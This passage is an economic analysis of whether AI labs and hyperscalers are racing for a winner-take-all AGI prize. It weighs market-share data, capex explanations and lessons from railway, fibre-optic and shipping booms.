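| Chatbot sessions (September) | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

In 2026, ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Its much larger share of sessions suggests that many people have tried Gemini but use ChatGPT out of habit, although the two measures come from different firms and months.

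The first row is the best evidence for a winner-take-most market. A year earlier, the shares were 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares. By that measure, the market went from the equivalent of about three and a half equal firms to about two and a half in one year. Google's share more than halved in a year when its models mostly trailed the leaders, so a firm that falls a little behind can lose much of its market share.

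But leadership has also changed hands. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic was too small for Korinek and Vipra's source to list separately. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, may already be the next challenger. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. The market looks more like a series of contests, in which the firm with the best model gets most of the new business for a while, than a single race with a permanent winner.

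A large market share doesn't prove that a firm has power over its customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become concentrated simply because better firms attract more customers. A firm with power could raise prices without losing many customers.

AI prices are falling. In Kharazian's data, the average price of a million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) fell by 21% in a month, although some of that drop may come from customers choosing cheaper models. Total AI spending rose by less than 2%, so customers must have used over a quarter more tokens. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

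Customers still pay a premium for the newest models. Open-weight models have 19% of business usage but only 4% of the spending, so customers pay more than five times as much per unit of usage for closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the best open models can now do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If so, the premium is partly for quality and partly for convenience or trust, and it may shrink as customers learn which tasks don't need the best model.

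### What is a three-month lead worth?

METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, a firm with a three-month lead can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower can (2^(3/3.6)), or 27-hour tasks when the follower can do 15-hour ones. A six-month lead makes the ratio 3.2, and a one-year lead makes it 10.

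The follower still reaches 27 hours three months after the leader does, so the leader has each new kind of work to itself for only that long. If a new kind of work yields the same profit every year, the first three months are worth 2.4% of the total at a discount rate of 10%. The leader earns more than that only if customers stay after a rival can do the same work. The table assumes that the leader wins every customer at the start and never has to cut its prices.

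| Remaining customers who leave each year after a rival catches up | Leader's share of the total value |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 6% |

If half the customers leave each year, doubling the lead to six months raises the leader's share only from 14% to 16%. Halving the rate at which customers leave raises it to 27%. If the leader has to match its rivals' prices to keep any customers, it may earn little after the first three months even if nobody leaves.

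A short lead is worth more in a market that is growing quickly. Business spending on AI grows by about half every three months at the rate Menlo Ventures reports. If all that growth came from work that only the newest models could do, a lab that stayed three months ahead would always have about a third of the market to itself. If growth slowed to 50% a year, the same lead would give it about a tenth. A lab can therefore make good money from a small lead as long as AI keeps opening up new work, but it has to keep spending to stay ahead.

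### Could the lead grow?

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best model does research faster and pulls further ahead. They think the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, could create a large monopoly. Whether a lead grows depends on how much it speeds up research and how quickly followers can copy the leader.

Suppose a three-month lead lets a lab do research 20% faster than its followers, so it gains 0.2 months of progress every month. If the followers close a tenth of the gap each month by copying, they regain 0.3 months and the lead shrinks. If they close only a twentieth, they regain 0.15 months and the lead grows, slowly at first and then faster as the longer lead speeds up the lab's research further. A small change in how well labs keep their secrets could therefore determine whether the market has one winner or several.

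Companies that copy the leading AI developers seem to have kept pace so far. AI was already writing more than a quarter of Google's new code in late 2024, but two years later the best open-weight model was about as far behind at release as Llama had been. By the end of 2026, there was little sign among public models of the uncatchable leaders that Anthropic had predicted in 2023.

That could change quickly, and outsiders might not notice. A lab could keep its best model for its own research while its public releases stayed only a few months ahead. The same lead would also matter more if progress sped up. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to one, a three-month lead would be an eightfold advantage. The follower would still reach the same level three months later, so the leader would have to use those months to gain a lasting advantage, such as by signing up customers, buying scarce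 computing capacity or stopping its rivals from copying.

### Who would get the money from AGI?

The first lab to build AGI might have too few chips to meet the demand for it. Suppose an hour of a chip's time can produce $4 of value with ordinary AI and $10 with AGI. While only one lab has AGI, it can outbid everyone else by paying a little over $4, and it keeps almost $6. Once a second lab has AGI, the two will bid the price up to nearly $10, and the chip's owner will get nearly all the gain. A lab can protect itself by signing long contracts for chips before AGI arrives, which gives it a reason to commit to more capacity than it needs today.

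Suppliers further back in the supply chain can also take a share of the profits. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, when the labs were cutting their prices to barely above running costs. Anyone whose cooperation AI companies need can also bargain for a share. United Airlines and eBay, for example, have moved to block AI agents, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. If the labs compete hard enough on price, most of the benefit will go to their customers.

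The labs received 69% of business spending on deploying AI in 2026, up from 50% a year before. Revenue from their own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, while other companies' coding products brought in $10 billion. Anthropic's share offering valued it at $1.4 trillion, or about 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors wouldn't pay that much if they expected AI models to become a cheap commodity, but they don't have to expect a monopoly either, since a market worth many trillions could justify such valuations for several firms.

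Governments might also limit what a winner could keep. Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that regulators might have to treat the leading labs like public utilities, with rules on prices and equal access. In the later paper, they considered making labs share their research and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. The case for intervening would be much stronger with AGI, because its owner would have political power as well as money. A government could instead strengthen the leader, for example by cutting rivals off from chips or restricting open models. Späth thinks the contest between the United States and China is winner-take-all. If their governments agree, each will probably want a leading lab of its own, which would make a single worldwide winner less likely.

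### What would settle the question?

The best evidence for a single winner would be a leader that raised its prices and kept its customers. Other evidence would be businesses no longer paying for a second lab's models, or open-weight models falling from three months behind to a year behind while the leader credited its own models for the longer lead. A more worrying sign would be a lab that stopped selling its best model and used all its computing capacity for research, because it would be giving up revenue now for a lead it expected to grow.

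The case for several winners would be stronger if a lab announced a major breakthrough and others matched it within a few months, particularly if the breakthrough was in automating AI research. It would also be stronger if the leading lab kept changing, or if the premium for the newest models fell. Falling prices alone are weaker evidence, because platforms have often lost money for years before one came to dominate.

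### What if the belief is false?

A false belief that one firm will win the market can raise spending as much as a true one. Suppose five equal firms think they are in a Tullock contest for a $4 trillion prize. They spend $0.64 trillion each, or $3.2 trillion in total. If each was always going to get a fifth of the market, every firm receives $0.8 trillion and still makes a profit of $0.16 trillion. Their accounts would look healthy even though they had spent $3.2 trillion competing for market shares that the spending could not change.

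If price competition also reduces the market's value to the firms to $2 trillion, each firm gets $0.4 trillion and loses $0.24 trillion. Anyone who expects one winner can easily miss this second mistake, because a monopolist wouldn't have to cut its prices as a firm with four equal rivals would.

A firm that realized early that the market had room for several firms could spend less and earn more than the others. But it would still have to keep up with them, which becomes more expensive when they are racing. In the example with room for four labs, each needed $25 billion a year to stay at the frontier. If fear of losing leads them to spend $50 billion each and the market doesn't grow, there is room for only two. The other two will run out of money, and their failure will look like proof that the market never had room for four.

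## Can the spending be explained without a race for AGI?

The companies could be spending this much without expecting anyone to win a race for AGI. They may have customers waiting or an existing business to protect. Their executives may be too optimistic, or may control cash that shareholders can't make them return. Investors may also have rewarded the spending. Any of these would raise capital spending, as a race for AGI would, but their other effects would differ.

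| Explanation | What it predicts | What a race for AGI predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Demand exceeds capacity | Data centres are full, prices hold up, and building slows once customers have enough | Companies respond to rivals' plans even when their own demand hasn't changed |
| Companies are defending an existing business | Spending is in proportion to the business at risk, and keeping up is enough | Companies with little to lose also spend heavily, and being first matters |
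| Executives are too optimistic | Companies overlook how much their competitors are building | Companies watch their competitors closely |
| Managers have cash and weak shareholders | Spending rises and falls with spare cash | Companies borrow when the cash runs out |
| Share prices reward spending | Companies cut back when investors object | Companies carry on |

A company that spends on AI to defend its existing business is still competing with rivals, and this can be just as expensive as racing for AGI. But the company would have the same reason to spend if AGI were impossible.

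### Customers in the queue

The case that demand explains the spending is strong. In the first half of 2026, only 1.4% of data centre capacity in North America's eight main markets was vacant, even though supply had grown by a third in a year, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Tenants had already leased more than 80% of the capacity under construction. Rents were still rising, although CBRE had found that the increases were slowing in late 2025 after three years of double-digit growth.

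These figures are weaker evidence of demand for AI than they seem, because the tenants include hyperscalers and AI companies. A building counts as full once a company like Microsoft has rented it, even if no one is using the computers inside.

The price of renting a chip is better evidence. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then newer chips did the same work much more cheaply, so the H100 should have been losing value. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and has an interest in a busy market, but Microsoft (2026) described the same shortage on its July earnings call. When its engineers freed up capacity, customers bought it within the quarter.

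Some of the chip shortage may exist because customers fear a shortage. SemiAnalysis found customers refusing to give up chips they had already secured, and cloud companies buying early to avoid further price rises. Suppose ten customers need 100 chips each and 1,200 are available to rent. That is more than enough, but if each customer asks for 130 to be safe, the market looks 100 chips short. The extra orders will disappear as soon as customers stop worrying about supply.

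Demand from the labs is a bigger problem for this explanation, because they may be ordering capacity to win the race. Microsoft's backlog of orders grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI, so OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the growth. But customers other than the frontier labs provided nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue that year, and all the growth in its backlog in the final quarter.

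The labs also pay for some of their computing with money the hyperscalers invested in them, an arrangement called circular financing. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), these deals pay for more expensive training, which then justifies a higher valuation when the lab next raises money.

Chip rental prices and AI spending haven't always moved together. In 2025, H100 rents were low because many providers had chips to spare, yet the five largest spenders raised their capex by 69%. But better chips were bound to push down the price of older ones, and Microsoft was already short of capacity. In October 2025, its executives expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*). The shortage still hadn't ended a year after they said this.

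### Protecting an old business

Each of the big four has an existing business that AI could damage. In Tully's article, Brightman argues that Amazon would lose cloud customers without AI services, Microsoft would lose office-software customers to Google, Alphabet would lose its edge in search, and Meta would lose advertising to the other three. Brightman thinks the companies are right to spend but may only preserve their positions, without making shareholders any richer.

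A rough calculation shows how far this argument can go. Microsoft's operating profit was about $155 billion in the year to June 2026. If that profit would continue forever without growing, it is worth $1.55 trillion at a 10% discount rate. Microsoft plans to spend about $146 billion more on capex in 2026 than it did in 2022. Suppose the extra spending earns nothing new and only prevents losses:

- Three years of it would cost about $363 billion in present value, so it would be worthwhile if it saved 23% of the business.
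- If Microsoft had to continue forever, the cost would be $1.46 trillion, and the spending would have to save 94% of the business.

Defending its existing business can therefore justify a burst of heavy spending by Microsoft, but not permanently heavy spending unless AI threatens almost everything it sells. New AI revenue would lower both percentages.

Spending isn't closely proportional to the business at risk. Oracle's capex was $5 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $65 billion in 2026. Most of the increase is to serve new customers such as OpenAI, and no part of Oracle's old business seems to have needed that much protection.

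OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to protect, but they could lose customers to rivals. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that an AI model's share of revenue falls by 3.2 log points a year as rivals improve. At that rate, a model that is never updated would keep only about 4% of its original share after twelve months. A lab therefore has to keep developing new models to keep its share, whether or not any of them leads to AGI.

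The paper also finds that this kind of competition leads developers to invest less than would be best for society. A developer that improves its model takes revenue from its rivals, but that revenue is only three-quarters as large as the benefit customers get without paying for it. The result concerns investment in models, so it doesn't show whether the companies are building too many data centres.

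Apple fits the defence explanation well. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* points out that most companies can use AI without building infrastructure, because they buy AI services from cloud providers. Apple can do the same, and people still need a phone or computer to talk to a chatbot. But if the first company to reach AGI were going to capture most of the economy's value, Apple would have as much to fear as Microsoft. Apple's leaders may not expect that outcome, or they may have concluded that they would lose the race and should save their money.

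### Overlooking the competition

Companies can overbuild without trying to beat anyone. Each may see the same growing demand and forget that its competitors see it too.

Companies can overbuild without racing for AGI if they underestimate how much their competitors will build. Suppose capacity rents for $100 a unit, minus $1 for every unit on the market, and costs $40 a unit to build. If four companies correctly predict one another's plans, each builds 12 units, the rent is $52, and each company makes $144. If each company instead expects the others to build only half as much as they really will, each builds about 17 units, the rent falls to about $31, and each company loses $147.

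Economists call this mistake competition neglect, and studies of shipping and other industries have found signs of it. Competition neglect differs from a race in how companies react to news of a rival's investment. If a rival announces a huge new data centre, a company in a race may build more, while a company that neglects competition will hardly change its plans, even though the announcement is a good reason to build less.

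AI executives almost certainly know what their competitors are spending, since the largest spenders publish their budgets every quarter. They have also considered the danger of a glut. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked in July 2026 how the company would cope with overbuilding, he said everyone was reading a book about 1873, the year a financial panic ended an American railway boom. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company could slow its purchases of chips, which made up most of its capital spending and took less time to order than buildings did to construct.

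Four companies that each plan to slow down when demand weakens could still build too much before they notice that it has. Executives can also know about every rival's data centres and still overestimate how many customers will come. This optimism is very hard to distinguish from a race, because both involve a high estimate of what AI will be worth.

### Spare cash and rising shares

In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on expanding their companies instead of returning it to shareholders. This fits the beginning of the AI boom, when the hyperscalers paid for most of their investment out of profits. It also fits Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, but not Apple, which had plenty of cash and returned much of it to shareholders.

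By 2026, AI companies were no longer limited to spending their spare cash. AI-related companies issued $250 billion of bonds in the first half of the year, according to Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026). In the third quarter, Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow, while Microsoft's was 78% of operating cash flow. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between companies that can still fund their own spending and those that increasingly depend on capital markets. Borrowing doesn't rule out bad management, but companies that borrow also have to persuade lenders to fund the spending.

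Share prices could encourage spending in several ways. Executives own shares, so they gain if investors welcome a bigger AI budget, and a high share price makes it cheaper to raise money. Executives may also treat share prices as information about their market. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2016), in *Ripple Effects of Noise on Corporate Investment*, found that companies cut investment significantly when their competitors' shares fell for reasons unrelated to the business, apparently because managers mistook noise for news. If managers make the same mistake when share prices rise, overpriced AI shares would make the whole industry build too much.

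This explanation works better for the start of the boom than for 2026. According to TeckNexus, investors were sceptical when the hyperscalers raised their spending plans for that year, and the companies' shares came under pressure. The companies later raised those plans again. SemiAnalysis found a similar mismatch among the neoclouds in the spring, when their share prices were near the bottom of their recent range even though chip rents were rising. High valuations matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors have paid for much of their growth.

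### Do companies copy their rivals' investment?

Companies in the same industry tend to invest at the same time, but that could be because they have the same customers. *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2017) separates the effect of shared customers from companies' responses to each other's investment, using data on more than 6,000 American public companies between 1996 and 2011.

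If shoe companies in Boston start investing more, a Boston furniture maker often does too, because it picks up the same local knowledge. A competing furniture maker in Austin doesn't have that knowledge, so if it also invests more, it is probably responding to its competitor. Bustamante and Frésard found that companies raised their investment by 10% when their competitors' investment rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. When they replaced the real competitors with random companies from the same cities, the effect disappeared. In the published version (2021), they report that the pattern holds in a large majority of sectors.

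Bustamante and Frésard attribute this race-like pattern to companies learning from one another's investments. A competitor's new factory will push prices down, which is a reason to build less, but it also suggests that the competitor expects strong demand, which is a reason to build more. Smaller companies with poorer information responded most strongly, as would be expected if they were learning from others. Bustamante and Frésard also tested whether managers copied other companies to protect their reputations, as Buntz suggests AI executives do, and found that this was unlikely to explain the results.

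Their findings make it harder to use imitation as proof of a race. If Alphabet raises its budget after Microsoft does, it may be afraid of losing, or it may think Microsoft knows more about customer demand. The hyperscalers should have less to learn from one another than small companies do, since they can see their own orders. But nobody knows what demand for AI will be in 2030, so even a large company might treat a rival's spending as evidence of it.

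Ozoguz, Rebello and Wardlaw (2018), in *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices*, found that companies usually invest more when their competitors' shares are highly valued, but less when the highly valued competitor is an industry leader or a particular threat to them. The second finding fits models of patent races in which followers become discouraged better than it fits an arms race in which everyone matches the leader.

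None of these studies covers the AI boom, and most industries don't have a prize like AGI. A 10% response is also small compared with the 84% rise in capex at the four largest hyperscalers in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Ordinary learning from competitors could have contributed to that rise, but it probably didn't cause most of it.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to build. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Yet the four largest American cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion that year,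 counting Microsoft's spending by calendar year.

If share prices had been driving the spending, the fall in Nvidia's shares should have made executives hesitate. But the market recovered within months, and the companies had probably settled much of their budgets already. Meta had announced its budget three days before the fall.

R1 gave companies racing to AGI reasons to try harder and reasons to hold back. It brought a new rival close to the leaders, which in models of patent races makes everyone try harder. But it also suggested that others could copy a leader's work quickly and cheaply, which makes being first less valuable. Demand explains the episode more easily, because cheaper AI can attract enough new customers to fill more data centres than before.

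### Microsoft steps back

In February and March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data centre leases and abandoned other projects totalling about 2 gigawatts. They linked the decision partly to Microsoft not wanting to provide more capacity for training OpenAI's models, and said that Google and Meta had taken some of the space.

A company convinced that the first lab to reach AGI would win everything would be unlikely to leave scarce capacity to its rivals. Doing so was less risky for Microsoft than it looks, because it owned a large part of OpenAI and would have shared in its success. But Microsoft also still wanted to build. By October 2025 it was planning to increase its AI capacity by more than 80% in a year, as CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports, and it was still short of capacity.

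Microsoft's later statements suggest that it is not trying to be first. In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella says Microsoft aims for its own models to match the leading ones within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. He also dismisses relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity", and says Microsoft will wait for a wider range of business if the price isn't right.

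Microsoft, which is content to be a few months behind in AI models, expects to spend about $170 billion in 2026. That is more than Meta expects to spend, though Meta's chief executive talks much more about superintelligence. Microsoft evidently has reasons to spend on this scale other than winning a race for AGI.

Not every company has increased its spending along with its rivals. In China, Alibaba has committed about $53 billion over three years and ByteDance plans about $23 billion of capex for 2026, but Tencent's quarterly capex fell in late 2025, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. Futurum Group attributes the fall to Tencent's concern for profits, though American limits on chip exports may also have reduced its spending.

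### Why the budgets kept rising

In January 2026 the four largest spenders planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, by Fitzgerald's count, which includes an estimate for Microsoft. By July the total was $720–745 billion. A race would explain why all four companies' figures rose, but so would a broad increase in customer demand for AI.

Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices, which can raise a company's budget even if it doesn't plan to install more chips. SemiAnalysis reported early in 2026 that contract prices for two common types of memory chip were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Microsoft said that more expensive components had raised its capital expenditure.

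Changes in accounting can also hide spending. In July Microsoft began to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. Under accounting rules, this moved some future leases out of capex and lowered its forecast for the year to $175 billion, although its investment plans hadn't changed.

Meta's increase is the hardest to attribute to waiting customers. Over the year, Meta raised the bottom of its spending range from $115 billion to $135 billion, while telling investors that its Muse AI models were still very expensive to run. It expects the models to become profitable once it has cut their running costs more than tenfold and their revenue has grown. AI improves Meta's advertising, which gives the company a defensive reason to spend, but a large part of the budget must rest on optimism about new products, a wish not to be late to superintelligence, or both.

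### How much can each explanation carry?

Customer demand can explain the largest share of the spending at the companies with big cloud businesses. Microsoft is on course to double its capacity in two years, or about 41% a year. Its backlog of orders, excluding OpenAI's, grew by 25%. Expanding only in line with those orders would have required roughly three-fifths of the new capacity. This estimate is crude because the backlog includes office software and leaves out customers who pay as they go. The backlog also includes orders from Anthropic, which may be buying computing capacity because of the race.

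Protecting their existing products gives Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta a reason to build before the revenue arrives, and it could justify several years of spending at the current rate. It explains little of the spending by Oracle and the neoclouds. Cash made it easy for the hyperscalers to start, and high valuations have helped the labs raise money, but neither explains why budgets kept growing after the cash ran short and investors began to object. Optimism can't be assigned its own share of the spending because it also increases the shares due to other causes. A company that overestimates AI will expect too many customers and see too great a threat to its old products.

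A race for AGI most plausibly explains the labs' own orders and part of Meta's budget. That is still a lot of money, since OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts worth about $1.4 trillion.

These motives also strengthen one another. Suppose new demand leads each of four companies to add $10 billion to its budget, and each also adds 30 cents for every extra dollar its average rival spends. Each company ends up adding $14.3 billion, so the total increase is $57 billion instead of $40 billion. The total is the same whether companies respond to their rivals' spending because they fear losing AGI, fear losing search, or believe the rivals have better information.

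For the same reason, the spending that depends on the race is probably larger than the labs' own orders. If the labs stopped racing and cancelled some of their contracts, chips would be cheaper to rent and other customers would have less reason to hoard them. Alphabet would also face a weaker threat to its search business. Some spending that looks like a response to ordinary demand, or a sensible defence, would therefore disappear as well.

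## What did earlier building booms cost, and who gained?

Investors have funded hurried building booms before, and the older ones show who lost money and what the public kept. The booms in British railways in the 1840s, American fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s and bulk cargo ships worldwide in the 2000s all ended with too much capacity. The builders had different reasons, though, and only the railway companies seem to have built mainly because they feared one another.

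### British railways

FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* recounts how the Liverpool and Manchester line, which opened in 1830, soon made large profits and showed investors that passenger railways could be profitable. In the autumn of 1845, the promoters of an estimated 1,263 new railways were trying to submit their plans to Parliament before a deadline. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites estimates that railway construction reached 6.7% of GDP in 1847. By comparison, the five largest AI spenders' worldwide capital expenditure in 2026 is about 2.4% of American GDP.

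The new railway lines cost more than promoters promised and earned less. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives figures for the industry and for the East Anglian Railway, an extreme case. The last row divides revenue by cost.

| Per mile of new line | Industry, promised | Industry, actual | East Anglian, promised | East Anglian, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 | £8,786 | £18,342 |
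| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 | £1,070 | £687 |
| Revenue as a share of cost | 10% | 2.5–5% | 12% | 3.7% |

Railway companies had to pay their running costs out of that revenue before shareholders got anything. By April 1850, railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak. Dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850.

Campbell and Turner argue that the established companies expanded to protect themselves. In 1843 the London and South Western had the only railway between London and Southampton. By 1850 a passenger could travel 56 miles of an 88-mile journey on the Great Western and use the London and South Western only for the rest. Campbell and Turner used old timetables to find the shortest route between every pair of stations, then checked whether passengers would have an alternative if each stretch of track were closed. The share of stretches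 with no alternative fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850.

They also estimated how much competition each company would have faced if it had merged with others but built nothing new. The companies that would have faced the most competition built the most. Campbell and Turner compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, and think each company was right to expand once the others had. In 1850 the companies with larger networks also earned higher returns on their capital, but this is limited support for their view, because profit figures exist for only 17 companies and the largest may have started with the best routes.

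The boom consisted of many local contests, most of them defensive. A company could join without expecting a single national winner, as long as it believed that a route could support one profitable line and that a rival would build it otherwise.

Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors could have seen from trustworthy figures available at the time that there would not be enough demand. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that investors forecast dividends well in the short term but not further ahead, and regards them as rational but short-sighted. Investors also had an encouraging precedent in the railway mania of the 1830s, which was just as speculative and which Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, shows was profitable for investors.

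The public did better than the shareholders. During the 1840s passenger numbers rose by 180% and passenger receipts by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less, partly because of competition. Odlyzko thinks one can easily argue that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole. But in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), the historian William Quinn says it left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. A Railway Board had tried to plan a national system, but Parliament ignored about a third of its recommendations, and the government disbanded it in July 1845, just before the rush.

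### American fibre

American telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Internet traffic was doubling roughly once a year, but executives at WorldCom's internet business told audiences it was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 2,000-fold in three years, rather than eightfold.

Anyone who believed the higher figure did not need to expect a monopoly, because there would be enough traffic to fill everyone's cables. The fibre boom therefore looks more like shared optimism about a growing market than a race for one prize. Much of the money was borrowed, and WorldCom, Global Crossing and 360networks all went bankrupt.

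The estimate that 85–95% of the cable lay unused at the peak exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs about the same whether a company puts ten strands of fibre in it or a hundred. Suppose the digging costs $80 million and a hundred strands cost $20 million. If only ten strands ever carry traffic, 90% of the fibre is idle, but leaving out the other ninety would have saved $18 million of the $100 million total. The larger waste came from companies digging separate trenches along the same routes.

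### Ships, and forgetting the competition

A dry bulk ship carries loose cargo such as iron ore, coal or grain. In December 2001 an owner could lease out a five-year-old ship of a common size for $5,325 a day, or sell it for $14 million. By December 2007 the same kind of ship leased for $61,000 a day and sold for $89 million, largely because China was importing so much ore. Orders for new ships rose from less than 10% of the existing fleet in 2001 to more than 75% in August 2008.

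Ships take 18 to 36 months to build, so many ordered during the boom arrived after demand had fallen. Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, calculate that someone who bought a ship in December 2007 and leased it out for a year lost 76%. The value of the world's bulk carriers fell from $549 billion in June 2008 to roughly $180 billion in 2011.

Hundreds of firms owned ships, and none had more than a few percent of the fleet, so none could have expected to win the whole market. Greenwood and Hanson instead blame the overinvestment on two mistakes, the more interesting of which is competition neglect.

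Suppose trade grows enough to keep 100 more ships busy at normal lease rates. If every owner foresees only half of what the others will order, they keep ordering until they expect 100 new ships. By then they have ordered 200, and lease rates fall below normal when the ships arrive. In practice, building costs rise when shipyards are busy, which limits orders, but owners still order too many.

Owners' other mistake was to overestimate how long high demand would last. On average, 68% of an unusual rise in demand remained a year later, but owners behaved as if 80% would. After three years, 31% remained, while owners would have expected 51%.

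Greenwood and Hanson used data from 1976 to 2010 to test whether owners underestimated their rivals' response, a mistake called competition neglect, and whether they were too optimistic about demand. A model in which owners foresaw everything correctly fitted poorly, with a misfit score of 107. Adding competition neglect alone cut the score to 60, adding excessive optimism about demand alone cut it to 68, and adding both cut it to 46. In the best-fitting version, owners foresaw about half of their rivals' response.

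When ships' earnings were one standard deviation higher, the return on owning a ship over the next two years was 16.7 percentage points lower. When orders were one standard deviation higher, the two-year return was 15.2 points lower. These differences are large, given that owning a ship earned on average 6 points a year more than safe government bonds.

Greenwood and Hanson had no surveys of shipowners, so they inferred owners' beliefs from prices and orders. The alternative explanation, that owners knowingly accepted low returns in booms, is hard to believe because at the worst moments the expected return was 43 percentage points below that of safe bonds, and earnings became riskier after booms. Poor demand forecasts may matter more in other parts of the industry. Jeon (2017) reports that many experts blame such forecasts for overcapacity in container shipping.

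AI companies can see each other's published budgets, but this may not prevent competition neglect, because shipowners had good information too. The broker Clarkson has compiled monthly figures for the industry's whole order book since 1996, and the largest boom in the data came afterwards. Shipowners could see what rivals had ordered but evidently did not work out how it would affect prices. However, AI companies have more analysts than the average shipping firm, which owns five ships, and they have only a few large rivals to watch.

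### Benefits the inventor doesn't keep

Spending on a new technology can be worthwhile even when investors lose money, because most of the value goes to people who didn't invent it. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, measured this for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He found only a weak link between productivity growth and profit margins, which suggests that innovators kept little of the benefit. He estimated that innovators at first keep 5–10% of what their innovations save, and assumed that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them.

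NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. A rough calculation gives a similar share, about 2.3%, assuming that innovators keep 7% of the benefit at first, their share shrinks by 20% a year, the benefit lasts forever and the discount rate is 10%.

Harford, who gives Nordhaus's estimate as 3.7%, concludes that AI investments could easily be good for society and catastrophic for investors. That is possible, but the estimate is not good evidence that investors will do badly. It counts only profits beyond what innovators needed to cover their costs and earn a normal return on their investment, so every one of them could have got its money back even with a figure of 2% or 4%. The average also hides large differences. Drug companies keep a substantial part of the value of their products, while farmers have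 kept very little of the gain from rapid productivity growth.

A more direct comparison has to weigh spillovers against business stealing. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) makes this comparison with data on American companies. A company's research should help companies that use similar technology and hurt those that sell to the same customers. These two groups only partly overlap, so the two effects can be measured separately.

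A simple correlation between companies' research and their neighbours' success would be misleading, because a promising new field attracts many companies at once. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies for reasons unrelated to its promise.

They found that spillovers were much larger than business stealing, and that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the company. Suppose a company spends $100 on research and gains $20 a year, of which $5 comes from rivals. If other companies gain $25 a year by using what it learned, society gains $40 a year ($20 − $5 + $25). *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) added data up to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns on additional research had risen from about three to about four.

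The companies in these studies were already competing, and some of them must have duplicated one another's work, but society would still have gained if they had done more research. So even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all solving the same problems separately, the duplication shows overinvestment only if it costs more than other people gain from what the labs learn.

### Which AI spending has spillovers?

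Bloom and colleagues' result applies best to AI research, where followers have learned quickly from the leaders. The labs' growing secrecy reduces these spillovers, but employees can still leave and take what they know with them.

The result applies much less well to data centres. Competitors learn very little when a company installs another 100,000 chips of a familiar type. Its customers may gain from lower prices, but part of that gain is money the company's rivals used to earn. A lab can also use the same chips either to test a new training method or to answer customers' questions.

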